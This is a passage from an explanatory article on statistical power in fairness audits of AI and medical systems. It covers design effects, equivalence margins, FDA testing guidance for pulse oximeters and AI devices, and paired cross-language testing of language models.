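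When the auditor tests whether a repair has narrowed the gap between two groups, using fresh cases for each version, the N cases are split into four sets of N/4. The variances of the four means add up to 16σ²/N, so the standard error is 4σ/√N, double that of the gap in a single version tested on all N cases. The auditor again needs four times as many cases to get the same precision.

Suppose the old version fails on 10% of one group's cases and 15% of the other's, and the new version fails on 10% of both. Detecting the original gap took 1,366 cases in total, and detecting that it has closed takes about 5,000. That is slightly less than four times as many, because the second group's lower failure rate also has a lower variance.

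If the old audit had 683 cases per group, the auditor can't save money by reusing its results and testing only the new version. The old audit's standard error alone is as large as a test for a 5-point change allows, so even a million new cases would not give 80% power. An auditor who expects to check a repair later should make the first audit larger than it otherwise needs to be, or keep the recordings so that the same calls can be run through both versions. Using the same calls removes much of the sampling error, because each call's result is compared across the two versions.

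Most repairs narrow a gap without closing it, and a partial improvement is far harder to detect. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in a blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. An interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect, which requires four times the sample size, and if the interaction is also half as large, the required sample size quadruples again.

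Only the first factor of four is a mathematical fact about interactions. The second holds only if the interaction is half the size of the overall effect. Some readers of the post objected that there was no reason to expect this in general. Gelman replied that it was a useful starting point and that the right figure depends on the application.

For a repair, the assumption means the new version halves the gap. If the second group's failure rate falls from 15% to 12.5%, the auditor needs about 20,900 cases in total to detect the improvement, 15 times as many as are needed to detect the original gap.

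Trying this with the original number of cases gives about a 10% chance of a significant result. Even a significant result would be misleading, because only a chance overestimate can reach significance. Gelman calculates that significant estimates in this situation are on average more than three times the true effect. A true improvement of 2.5 points would then appear, on average, as more than 7.5 points, which is larger than the original gap.

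Researchers sometimes judge repairs on very few cases. *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* (2026) describes an attempt to make a diabetes model work equally well for different ages. Each test set contained only 9 to 13 diabetic patients over 50, so a single patient could change that group's result by 8 to 11 points. The researchers repeated the experiment with five random splits of the data. The gap between age groups shrank in three, grew in one and stayed the same in one. It fell by 2.5 points on average, but the standard deviation across the splits was larger, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish the improvement from chance.

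### Repeated cases from the same people

The formulas so far assume that the cases are independent. Many tests of speech systems break this assumption, because recording 40 sentences from one person is much cheaper than recruiting 40 people. If the system has trouble with someone's voice, it will probably fail on several of that person's sentences, so the later ones add less information than the first.

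The within-speaker correlation, r, measures how strong this tendency is. It is 0 if two sentences by the same speaker are no more alike in their results than two sentences by different speakers, and 1 if the system either always fails or always succeeds with a given speaker. With m sentences per speaker, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)r. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, as PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect* explains for the same problem in surveys that sample many people at each of a few sites.

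Suppose a group has 50 speakers with 40 utterances each, and the correlation between results from the same speaker is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, so the 2,000 utterances give about as much information as 408 independent cases. An auditor who treats all 2,000 as independent will calculate standard errors that are less than half as large as they should be. If both groups have this design, a significance test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time will do so about 38% of the time.

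More recordings of the same people hardly help. Even with unlimited utterances, 50 speakers are equivalent to at most 50/0.1 = 500 independent cases. The next table shows several ways to reach the equivalent of 683 independent cases per group, again with a correlation of 0.1.

| Utterances per speaker | Speakers needed per group | Total utterances per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 683 | 683 |
| 5 | 192 | 960 |
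| 10 | 130 | 1,300 |
| 40 | 84 | 3,360 |

The cheapest row depends on how much it costs to recruit a speaker compared with recording and checking another utterance. Five or ten utterances per speaker is often a reasonable compromise.

The correlation is hard to know in advance, and the effective sample size is sensitive to it. In the example with 50 speakers, the effective sample size would be 678 if the correlation were 0.05 and 227 if it were 0.2. A pilot study with a few dozen speakers can give a rough estimate of the correlation. The same calculation applies to a language model that answers each prompt many times, with the prompt in place of the speaker.

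### Planning to show that a gap is negligible

To show that its system has no important gap, a developer has to set an equivalence margin, the largest gap it will treat as negligible, and show that the true gap lies within it. Finding no significant difference isn't enough to show that the gap is negligible.

*Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026) applies the standard method from drug trials to medical AI. The auditor runs two tests, one for each group, to rule out a gap in that group's favour larger than the margin. If both are significant at the 5% level, the auditor concludes that the gap is negligible. This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin.

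The sample size formula is similar to the earlier one. Each test is one-sided, so 1.645 replaces 1.96. If the true gap is zero, the estimate can stray too far in either direction, so the 20% chance of missing equivalence splits into 10% on each side, and 1.28 replaces 0.84. The sum is 2.93, and its square is 8.56. If both groups have a failure rate of p:

n = 8.56 × 2p(1 − p) / margin²

If both rates are 10%, a 5-point margin requires 617 cases per group and a 2-point margin requires about 3,850. These are close to the 683 and 3,840 needed to detect gaps of the same size. The clinic, with both rates at 4% and a 3-point margin, needs 731 calls per group. An auditor who plans for 903 will therefore have good power both to detect a 3-point gap and to rule one out if there is no gap.

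Assuming equal failure rates is optimistic, because real systems rarely treat two groups exactly alike. If the failure rates are 10% and 11% and the margin is 2 points, the true gap is only 1 point below the margin, and the developer needs about 11,600 cases per group instead of the 3,850 that equal rates would require. A developer that expects a small gap should include it in the calculation, because otherwise the test will probably be too small to show that an acceptable system is within the margin.

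Watson and colleagues measure gaps between groups as ratios. To allow comparison with other work, they borrow a margin of 0.80 to 1.25 from the four-fifths rule, but warn that the rule comes from another field and that each application needs its own margin. In their basic example, a quarter of the patients belong to the disadvantaged group, a quarter of all patients have the condition, and the system finds 75% of cases in both groups. An auditor needs 1,230 patients in total to show equivalence by comparing the share of cases found, but 11,067 by comparing the share missed.

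Both figures describe the same patients and the same errors. They differ because a margin of 0.80 to 1.25 around a 75% success rate runs from 60% to 94%, while the same margin around a 25% failure rate runs from 20% to 31%. A developer could therefore pass the test by comparing success rates, even if the same system would fail when failure rates are compared.

Watson and colleagues calculated power using the published results of a model that predicts whether colorectal cancer will return. The sample of 1,981 non-White and 2,249 White patients gave high power to show equivalence between the groups in the share of recurrences found, but almost none to show it in the share missed.

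A margin in percentage points avoids the problem and makes a lax margin easier to notice. Watson and colleagues point out that if a system finds 95 of 100 cancers in one group and 76 of 100 in another, the ratio is exactly 0.8, but few doctors would accept 19 more missed cancers in every 100. They suggest that a margin of 5 in 100 might be more reasonable.

Rarer conditions require more patients here too. In the basic example, comparing the share of cases found takes about 3,100 patients if 10% have the condition and about 30,700 if 1% do.

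### How often real tests fall short

Educational researchers often compare groups with ABROCA, which summarises how differently a model performs for two groups across all alarm thresholds. A ROC curve plots the share of true cases the model finds against its false-alarm rate. The area under this curve, the AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a random true case above a random other case. ABROCA is the area between the two groups' ROC curves. It can't be negative, so chance alone produces a value above zero even when the model works equally well for both groups.

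Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated how often a test based on this measure would detect a real difference. The test shuffles the group labels many times and checks whether the observed value is unusually large compared with the values from the shuffled data. With 500 students per group, it reached 80% power only when the two groups' AUCs differed by at least 0.1, such as 0.8 against 0.7. For a difference of 0.05, even 2,000 students in total were too few.

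These results were for groups of equal size. When one group made up 90% of the students, power to detect a difference of 0.1 stayed low even with 2,000 students in total. It also stayed low at that size when 90% of students had the same outcome. Borchers notes that test sets in studies of university students rarely exceed 2,000, so many published findings of "no bias" in this field may reflect only a lack of data.

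Medical audits also need large groups to detect a gap of a few points. Roy and colleagues simulated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and compared groups by 15 characteristics, including race, income and age. They estimated the power to detect a true 5-point gap at 9% with 500 patients per group, 45% with 4,000 and 73% with 8,000.

The detectable gaps in the same table are much too small to be consistent with those power figures. Recalculating both columns suggests that the power figures are based only on ill patients, about 15% of each group, while the detectable gaps are based on all patients. The power figures are the right ones for missed diagnoses. At the 30% rate assumed in the paper's formula, they imply a detectable gap of about 5 percentage points with 8,000 patients per group and about 21 points with 500.

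None of the simulated groups had 8,000 patients in the test data, and the median group had 308. For 12 of the 15 characteristics, the observed gap was too small to detect reliably in the smallest group. For age, the observed gap was 11 points and the smallest reliably detectable gap was 33. The age gap wasn't significant for any disease.

The detectable gap is only a rough guide, because some characteristics with smaller gaps were still significant for all 16 diseases, probably because the test also used false alarms, which come from the more numerous healthy patients. The group sizes and gaps come from the simulation, so they show how groups this small affect an audit, but not how common such groups are in real hospitals.

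In a simulation from *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), the researchers planted the same gap of 0.15 in groups of different sizes. Their method detected the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120.

Real test sets for commercial products are often too small as well. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies of AI products that read medical images. Only 77 reported both the number of patients and the product's performance for any group defined by sex, age or race.

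The reviewers then looked at 21 datasets for testing products that detect tuberculosis, and estimated that 14 had too few patients to compare men and women. For a product that finds 90% of cases, they required 139 men and 139 women with tuberculosis, or about 1,400 people of each sex if 10% have the disease. That is enough to estimate the share of cases found to within about 5 points for each sex separately. The standard wasn't strict, because by the two-group formula the smallest detectable gap between the sexes would still be about 12 points.

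A large dataset can fail this standard if the disease is rare. One of the 21 datasets had 3,047 people, but only about 0.2% of them had tuberculosis. Walston and colleagues calculated that it would need about 85,000 people of each sex.

A study can meet its recommended overall sample size and still include very few people from some groups. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* (2025) gives an example in which researchers develop a model to predict acute kidney injury. A widely used type of calculation gives a minimum of 511 patients. In a random sample of that size, about 370 would be White, 40 Black and 13 Asian. If a tenth of the Asian patients had the injury, that group would contain one or two cases.

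## Deciding who goes into the test: a narrow or a varied population

A random sample contains few people from small groups, but an auditor can instead choose who and what goes into the test. The clinic's auditor could use only clear recordings of simple bookings, which would make the two accents easy to compare. Or the auditor could include noisy streets, bad phone connections and callers who change their minds halfway through. The results would then apply to more of the calls the clinic receives, but the test might need many more calls. A sample that deliberately varies in group, language, device, setting or case type is called a heterogeneous test population.

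### Wide and narrow entry criteria in trials

Investigators make the same choice when they write a trial's eligibility criteria, the rules on who may take part. Yusuf, Held and colleagues (1990), in *Selection of patients for randomized controlled trials*, argue that simple, wide criteria are usually better. Most treatments that work have only moderate benefits, so a trial needs many patients to detect them. Wide criteria make those patients cheaper to recruit and the results relevant to more kinds of patients.

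Narrow criteria let investigators run a smaller trial by admitting only patients who contribute more information, such as those at high risk. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of strokes. Among patients with a 20% risk of stroke, it lowers the risk to 15%, and a trial needs about 1,800 patients by the two-group formula. Among patients with a 10% risk, a trial needs about 4,000.

But investigators also have to find the high-risk patients. If half of all patients have a 20% risk and half have a 10% risk, a trial open to everyone needs about 2,540 people. A trial restricted to the high-risk half needs 1,800, but investigators must screen about 3,600 patients to find them, so the wide trial would probably finish sooner.

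Howard, Algra and colleagues, in *Potential consequences for recruitment, power, and external validity*, reached a similar conclusion from real data. Some stroke prevention trials had admitted only patients with additional risk factors, to observe more strokes. The researchers applied two such sets of criteria to patients from three trials and one hospital series. The two sets looked much alike, but one would have excluded 21% to 28% of the patients and the other 56% to 73%. Neither set increased power enough to justify the exclusions.

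Investigators have also used narrow criteria to keep participants similar. According to *Inclusion of women in clinical trials*, this was one reason two large trials of heart disease prevention, the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial and the Physicians' Health Study, enrolled only men. Other reasons were that middle-aged women had less heart disease and that few doctors were women when the second trial began. These reasons were practical, but anyone who applied the results to women had to assume that the treatments worked about equally well in both sexes.

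### The dispute over sample size after 1993

In 1986 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, began to encourage researchers to include women in clinical studies. Its guidance was only advisory, according to *Science policies and practice of including and excluding women from clinical studies*. Four years later the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, concluded that the NIH had made little progress. *Twenty years and still counting* reports that the NIH had taken almost three years to publish guidelines for the policy.

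Congress then turned the policy into law with the NIH Revitalization Act of 1993. The Act covers ethnic minorities as well as women and doesn't allow cost as a reason for excluding them, according to *Strategies and methods to study female-specific cardiovascular health and disease*. It also requires large trials to allow a "valid analysis" of whether the treatment affects these groups differently.

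Trial statisticians worried that "valid" might mean every comparison between subgroups must have high power, which would make trials enormous. A trial planned for 2,000 people would need 42,000 if one subgroup made up 5% of participants, a 21-fold increase, and even more if several minority groups each made up less than 5%.

Some researchers also disputed that there was a problem. *Inclusion of women in clinical trials* summarises the argument of Meinert and colleagues, who found little evidence that women were under-represented. Nearly 68% of heart disease trials had enrolled both sexes, while 20.8% of cancer trials had enrolled only women and 8.7% only men. But a trial counts as enrolling both sexes even if very few of its participants are women, so these figures don't settle whether women were under-represented. *Strategies and methods* cites an early review of official summaries, which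 found that only about a third of participants in trials of newly approved drugs were women.

The NIH resolved the question of sample size by defining a valid analysis as one that is unbiased, even if its statistical power is low. Its policy distinguishes three scenarios, which *Fair inclusion of pregnant women in clinical trials* later used to examine when investigators may exclude pregnant women. If earlier evidence suggests the treatment affects groups differently, investigators must design the trial to answer its main question for each group. If the evidence suggests no difference, they don't have to recruit by group, though the NIH still encourages them to include everyone. If the evidence is unclear, they must include enough people for a valid analysis.

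This kept trials affordable but produced many subgroup results that are unbiased and very imprecise. Such results are useful mainly when someone combines them across trials. *The Integration of Sex and Gender Considerations Into Biomedical Research* explains that the NIH now requires investigators in the trials concerned to submit their analyses by sex, race or ethnicity to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. This makes the results easier to combine. Auditors of AI systems can't count on combining results across audits, because a developer may replace a system before anyone audits it a second time.

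### How variety costs power

Some measures become noisier when the test population is more varied. Testers often judge speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose half of a group are city speakers, with an average word error rate of 10%, and half are rural speakers, with an average of 30%. Within each half, individual rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, or a variance of 64. Each half's average is 10 points from the group's average of 20%, which adds 100 to the variance and brings it to 164. For the same precision, an auditor who compares two such mixed groups therefore needs about 2.6 times as many speakers as one who compares only the city speakers in each.

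For a yes-or-no outcome observed once per person, however, the variance is p(1 − p), which depends only on the overall failure rate p. If everyone in a group has a 10% chance of a failed booking, the variance is 0.09. If half have a 5% chance and half have a 15% chance, the variance is still 0.09. Adding difficult cases can raise the variance, but only by raising the failure rate.

Variety matters again if the auditor tests each person many times. In the group with chances of 5% and 15%, each person's chance is 5 points from the average, so the variance between people is 0.05², or 0.0025. Dividing this by the total variance of a single result, 0.09, gives a correlation of about 0.03 between results from the same person. With 40 utterances per person, the design effect is about 2.1, so the auditor needs about twice as many utterances as if everyone had the same 10% chance.

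More groups also mean fewer cases in each. The next table shows the effect for a fixed budget of 2,000 cases divided equally among the groups, with a failure rate of about 10%.

| Number of groups | Cases per group | Detectable gap between any two groups | Detectable gap between one group and all the others combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 3.8 points | 3.8 points |
| 5 | 400 | 5.9 points | 4.7 points |
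| 10 | 200 | 8.4 points | 6.3 points |
| 20 | 100 | 11.9 points | 8.6 points |

These figures are slightly optimistic, because a group that fails more often also has a higher variance. When one group fails 10% of the time and another fails more often, the detectable gap is about 4 percentage points with two groups and 10 with ten. Correcting for the 45 possible comparisons among ten groups would raise it further. To detect as small a gap between any two of ten groups as in a two-group test, the auditor needs 10,000 cases instead of 2,000.

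Comparing one group with everyone else takes fewer resources, but it can miss a problem that several groups share. If a system fails often and at the same rate for five of the ten groups, and rarely for the other five, each high-failure group is compared with a set that includes the other four, so the comparison understates its gap from the low-failure groups.

A wide group can also dilute a gap that affects only some of its members. Suppose the system fails on 10% of the reference group's cases. In a second group, it fails on 20% of cases from the fifth who speak a rural dialect and 10% of cases from everyone else. The second group's overall failure rate is 12%, so the 10-point gap appears as 2 points. A gap one fifth as large generally takes about 25 times as many cases to detect. In this example the ratio is closer to 20, with 196 cases per group for the 10-point gap and about 3,840 for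 the 2-point gap, because the higher failure rate among dialect speakers also has a higher variance.

Recording who speaks the dialect helps even if the auditor can't recruit more dialect speakers. A random sample of 700 people from the second group would include about 140 of them. Comparing those 140 with 700 people from the reference group gives 80% power to detect the 10-point gap. But the auditor has to decide to split the group by dialect before seeing the results, or the gap may be due to chance.

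### Sampling in proportion to population

The simplest way to get a varied sample is to draw cases at random from everyone who uses the system. Each group then appears in proportion to its size, so comparing a small group with a larger one requires a large sample. If the two groups' variances are equal, the total sample needed is proportional to 1/(s(1 − s)), as in a trial, where s is the smaller group's share. The total is 2.8 times what an even split needs when that share is 10%, 5.3 times at 5%, and 25 times at 1%.

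Mild imbalance between subgroups only slightly increases the sample size needed. Desai, Pieper and Mahaffey (2014), in *Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses*, give the example of a breast cancer trial that tests whether a treatment works differently on low-grade and high-grade tumours. The trial needs 449 patients if half have high-grade tumours and 517 if 70% do. Rarer characteristics have a larger effect. In calculations from *Multivariable risk prediction can greatly enhance the statistical power*, the power to compare patients with and without a risk factor that triples the odds of the outcome was 44% when half the patients had the factor and 26% when a tenth did.

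At the clinic, detecting a difference between failure rates of 4% and 7% takes about 1,800 calls if they are split evenly between the two accents. If the auditor picks calls at random, it takes about 11,700, more than the clinic receives in a month, and only about 585 of them would come from people with the second accent. The uneven split alone would multiply the number of calls needed by 5.3, but the increase is about 6.5 times because the smaller group also has the higher variance.

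Oversampling avoids this by taking more cases from small groups than their share of the population. British testers of police face recognition used a demographically balanced group of volunteers for this reason. But the average across the whole sample then no longer describes the population. Suppose the clinic's auditor checks 1,000 calls from each accent and finds failure rates of 4% and 24%. The sample average is 14%. Reweighting gives each group its real share, which produces the true rate for all callers: 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 24% = 5%.

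The weighted average has a standard error of 0.59 points, compared with 0.49 for an average from 2,000 random calls, so it is about as precise as an average from 1,350 random calls. But the standard error of the gap falls from 4.3 points to 1.5, which is a worthwhile tradeoff for an audit meant to measure the gap.

Weighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the sample, and it works only if the people sampled from each group are representative of that group. If the auditor recruits second-accent speakers through a community centre and mostly retired people volunteer, giving the group its correct weight doesn't make those volunteers typical of it.

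### Stratification and adjustment

Stratification means fixing in advance how many cases come from each category, such as noisy and quiet calls. It removes the part of the sampling error that comes from differences between categories, which is 100 of the 164 units of variance in the word error example. An auditor who fixes the numbers of city and rural speakers therefore gets the same precision from a mixed sample as from an equally large sample of city speakers alone.

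When each person gives only one yes-or-no outcome, fixing the numbers of people with 5% and 15% chances of failure helps much less. It removes 0.0025 of the 0.09 variance, or less than 3%. With 40 utterances per person, the same step would cancel the design effect of 2.1, if the auditor can tell the two kinds of people apart beforehand.

Covariate adjustment serves a similar purpose after the test, either by comparing cases that are alike in some other respect or by using a statistical model. It can account for things that are hard to control during recruitment, such as the noise level on each recording. In an audit, adjustment can change the size of the gap between groups, whereas in a randomised trial it mainly makes the estimate more precise, because random assignment has already made the arms similar on average.

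Suppose the booking system fails on 2% of simple bookings and 20% of complicated ones, whatever the caller's accent. Complicated bookings make up 10% of calls in the local accent and 40% of calls in the second accent. The overall failure rates are 3.8% and 9.2%, a gap of 5.4 percentage points. Adjusting for the type of booking reduces the gap to zero.

Both numbers are correct. Callers with the second accent lose more bookings, and the adjusted gap shows that the engineers should work on complicated bookings instead of accents. An auditor who publishes only the adjusted figure would hide a real difference in service.

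None of these methods recovers the cost of dividing a budget among many groups. Ten groups of 200 cases remain ten small groups.

### Whether narrowness costs an audit more

Arguably, a narrow sample does more damage to an audit than to a trial. Doctors can often apply a trial's result to other patients as a ratio. If a drug lowers the risk of stroke from 20% to 15%, it prevents a quarter of strokes, and a doctor whose patients have a 4% risk can estimate that the drug would lower it to 3%. An audit's failure rate depends directly on which cases are in the test, so it doesn't carry over to other groups in this way.

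In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes two phone apps that use the same diagnostic model to detect a skin disease. One app rejects more photographs as poor quality, and the FDA points out that it may look more accurate only because it has discarded difficult cases. The FDA recommends that makers check how many cases their software rejects and recalculate the results as if the device had failed on every rejected case.

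The ratio between two groups' failure rates doesn't necessarily carry over either. On ordinary calls, the clinic's system fails 24% of the time for the second accent and 4% for the local accent, a sixfold difference. If background noise raised the local accent's failure rate to 20%, the ratio could not stay at six, because the second accent's rate would have to be 120%.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, the dispute about men-only trials showed that trial results don't always carry over, because the ratio itself may differ between groups. Second, an auditor who knows the failure rate for each type of case can sometimes predict the overall rate elsewhere. At a clinic where half of all bookings are complicated, failure rates of 20% for those bookings and 2% for the rest would give an overall rate of 11%. But this works only if the test was varied enough to include both types of booking,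 and if complicated bookings are about as hard at the new clinic.

In its draft, the FDA also warns that AI-enabled devices may be more sensitive than traditional devices to peculiarities of the training or test data, so results from other countries may not apply to US patients. For this reason, makers may need a higher proportion of US patients in their tests.

The argument holds for failure rates and for tests that find no gap. If the clinic's auditor uses only clear recordings of simple bookings and finds equal failure rates, a large gap could still exist on noisy calls. A narrow test that does find a gap is more useful. If the system fails much more often on the second accent even in the easiest calls, the clinic has a problem whatever happens on the others. An auditor with a small budget could begin with a narrow set of calls on which a gap seems most likely, and pay for a varied test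 only if no gap appears there.

### Pulse oximeters: a regulator fixes the numbers

Regulators rarely specify how many people from each group must take part in a test. The FDA has done so for pulse oximeters, whose errors can depend on skin colour. Pulse oximeters are sensors, not AI systems, but testing them raises the same statistical question as auditing an AI system.

The FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) recommends a laboratory study with at least 150 healthy adults. Researchers lower the volunteers' blood oxygen under controlled conditions and compare the device's readings with measurements from blood samples. They sort the volunteers into three groups using the ten-shade Monk Skin Tone scale, and each group should include at least a quarter of them. MedTech Dive reports that the previous guidance, from 2013, recommended at least 10 people, including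 at least two with dark skin.

The draft treats the comparison as a test of equivalence. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in average error between any two skin-tone groups must lie within 1.5 percentage points when blood oxygen is above 85%, and within 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%. The FDA recommends at least 80% power for each criterion, which it says takes 150 or more people.

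A rough calculation shows why ten were too few. Suppose a device's average error varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With two dark-skinned volunteers and eight others, the confidence interval for the difference between the groups extends 2.3 points either way, so the device couldn't meet a 1.5-point margin even if the observed difference were zero. With 38 people in each group, the interval extends only 0.7 points either way.

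Several other rules stop a maker from meeting the quotas in name only:

- At least half of the darkest group must also have very dark skin according to an instrument that measures colour. Otherwise a maker could fill the group with its lightest members and dilute a gap.
- Men and women must each make up at least 40% of every skin-tone group, so that a difference between the sexes can't pass for a difference in skin tone.
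- At least 30% of the readings must fall in each of three ranges of blood oxygen, because errors are often worse when oxygen is low.
- The analysis must include everyone who enrolled, even if some of their readings are missing.

The FDA also asks for at least 3,000 pairs of readings, or about 20 per person. Because of the design effect, repeated readings can't substitute for more people, so it is sensible that the draft specifies both the number of people and the number of readings.

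The recommended population is otherwise narrow, consisting of healthy adults and excluding people with uneven skin tone on the forehead or where the sensor sits. This makes the effect of skin colour easier to isolate, but the patients who depend on these devices are often very ill. An FDA advisory panel said in 2022 that other factors, including poor blood flow, explain part of the difference between patients with light and dark skin. The draft recommends testing low blood flow separately, for example with a device that generates artificial signals. If dark skin and poor blood flow together cause larger errors than either does alone, a study of healthy volunteers would probably miss it.

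Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* summarises an article in which Lipnick, Ehie, Igaga and colleagues call the FDA's draft recommendations a great step forward but warn that they could have unintended negative consequences unless the agency refines them.

FDA listed its draft pulse oximeter guidance, under a new title, in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, but had still not completed it by October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it was then a second-tier priority for the next 12 months. Even a final version wouldn't be binding. The 2013 guidance recommended tests on diverse skin tones, but only 25% of the clearance summaries for pulse oximeters since 2013 mention them, according to Sleep Review. Some makers may have run such tests without mentioning them.

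### What the FDA asks of AI-enabled devices

The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in the same month as the pulse oximeter draft, is much less specific about numbers.

| | Pulse oximeters | AI-enabled devices |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | At least 150 | No fixed number, but the maker must justify the sample size |
| Mix of people | At least 25% in each of three skin-tone groups | Representative of the intended patients |
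| Setting | Laboratory | Several sites, for example three or more in different parts of the US |
| Largest acceptable gap | 1.5 or 3.5 points, depending on blood oxygen | None specified |
| Power to compare groups | At least 80% | Needed only if the maker makes a claim about a group |

Some of this difference is unavoidable. Pulse oximeters all measure the same thing and have a known weakness, so the FDA can specify the groups and the margin. AI-enabled devices range from skin disease apps to heart monitors, so no single list of quotas would suit them all. The AI draft instead recommends analysing results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, hospital and equipment. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, and makers should plan in advance how to handle multiple comparisons and repeated measurements.

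In a representative test on 2,000 patients, however, a group that makes up 5% of patients would have only 100 members, and few of them might be ill. The draft asks makers to include "reasonable numbers" from each group but doesn't say how many that is. This is close to the NIH's compromise, which requires an analysis but not much statistical power.

The rule about claims also gives makers an incentive to avoid claims about specific groups. A maker needs enough dark-skinned patients to support a statement that its device works well on dark skin, but it can include far fewer if it makes no such statement, even if doctors will use the device on the same patients either way. The draft asks for confidence intervals with all performance estimates, so a careful reader can see when a group's result is too imprecise to be reassuring. Asking makers to state the smallest gap the test could reliably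 detect for each group would make this clearer, without requiring the FDA to set quotas for every kind of device.

The FDA can still change the text of its AI guidance. Taylor lists finalising it among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI, both before and after they go on sale.

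## Comparing languages, dialects and user identities in language models

Testers of language models can send the same prompt in English and then in Korean, or change only the name or dialect of the person asking. Pulse oximeters can't be tested this way, because no volunteer can be retested with a different skin colour. Each prompt serves as its own control, so a test of the same size usually has more power than one that uses different prompts for each group. But translating a prompt can change what it asks for, and the person or program grading the answers may miss more failures in one language than in another.

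### How pairing adds power

Some requests are difficult in any language. If a tester uses different prompts for each language, one set may be harder by chance, and the two-group formula has to allow for that. Using the same prompts in both languages cancels out much of this difference in difficulty.

Suppose a tester sends 600 prompts in two languages, and the model fails on 10% of them in the first language and 15% in the second:

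| | Fails in second language | Succeeds in second language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in first language | 42 (7%) | 18 (3%) | 60 (10%) |
| Succeeds in first language | 48 (8%) | 492 (82%) | 540 (90%) |
| Total | 90 (15%) | 510 (85%) | 600 |

The gap comes entirely from the 66 prompts whose results differ between the languages. If the true failure rates were equal, each of those prompts would be as likely to fail only in the first language as only in the second, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √66, or 8.1. The actual difference is 48 − 18 = 30, which is 3.7 standard deviations, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. This method is called McNemar's test (1947).

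To plan a test, let b be the share of prompts that fail only in the first language and c the share that fail only in the second. Score each prompt +1 if it fails only in the second, −1 if it fails only in the first, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gap, c − b, and the average squared score is b + c. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so the standard error of the gap on n prompts is:

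√([b + c − (c − b)²] / n)

With b = 3% and c = 8%, the variance is 0.11 − 0.0025 = 0.1075, about half the 0.2175 that the two-group formula gives for the same failure rates. The next table shows the power to detect the 5-point gap with all 600 prompts and with the 120 that might belong to a single category of harm.

| Prompts in each language | Power with different prompts | Power with the same prompts |
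|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75% | 96% |
| 120 | 22% | 39% |

Pairing nearly doubles the power within the category, but the test would still miss the gap about three times in five.

The benefit of pairing depends on how often the same prompts fail in both languages. If failures in the two languages were unrelated, only 1.5% of prompts would fail in both, and a paired test would need 683 prompts for 80% power, the same as an unpaired one. With the 7% overlap in the example, it needs 338. If every prompt that failed in the first language also failed in the second, about 150 would be enough.

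*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models that had answered the same benchmark questions. The paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than the unpaired formula, with a range from 1.3 to 5.4. Results in two languages may overlap less than results from two models, so a tester should check the overlap in a pilot. When the prompts are the same, there is little reason not to pair the results, because pairing adds statistical power without requiring more data, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out.

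### Why repeated answers don't replace prompts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce an acceptable answer once and a harmful one the next time. Asking for ten answers to each prompt can only partly make up for having few prompts. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses a simple model, taken from earlier work by Miller, that shows why. Each score is the sum of a part that belongs to the question and random noise. Repetition averages out the noise but does not change the question's part.

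In a comparison of languages, the question's own part is how much changing the language matters for that prompt. Suppose it accounts for half of the 0.1075 variance in the example, and noise accounts for the other half.

| Design | Answers per language | Power to detect a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 120 prompts, one answer each | 120 | 39% |
| 120 prompts, ten answers each | 1,200 | 62% |
| 120 prompts, unlimited answers | Unlimited | 66% |
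| 1,200 prompts, one answer each | 1,200 | Over 99% |

Ten answers per prompt are still useful if good prompts are expensive to write. The worse mistake is to forget the design effect and analyse the 1,200 answers as if they came from 1,200 prompts. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, warns that this understates the standard error.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) uses 36 names to test whether a model's treatment of different groups of company founders changed over a year. When the researchers treated names, instead of individual calls to the model, as the unit of analysis, none of the nine changes was significant after correction for multiple tests. A joint test of all nine was still significant (P = 0.005), which is evidence that the model's treatment of founders changed but doesn't show for which group.

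### What translated prompts represent

A tester who translates English prompts into Telugu can find out whether the model handles the same request differently in the two languages. This comparison is useful, but it doesn't measure how often the model fails Telugu speakers, who may ask about other things, mix Telugu with English, or write Telugu in Roman letters. The translated prompts reflect what English-speaking test writers thought to ask, so translating more of them makes the estimate more precise but no more representative of how Telugu speakers use the model.

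Translation can also change the request itself. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, describe several examples from a test by an international network of government AI safety institutes:

- A prompt about forging handwriting became milder in Malay, because the translation used a neutral word for "copy".
- A prompt about copying a T.S. Eliot poem without permission was no longer a request to break the law for the Cantonese annotator, who judged answers in the context of Canada, where the copyright has expired.
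- The Farsi prompts were in formal Farsi, but people often write to chatbots in informal Farsi, which is substantially different.
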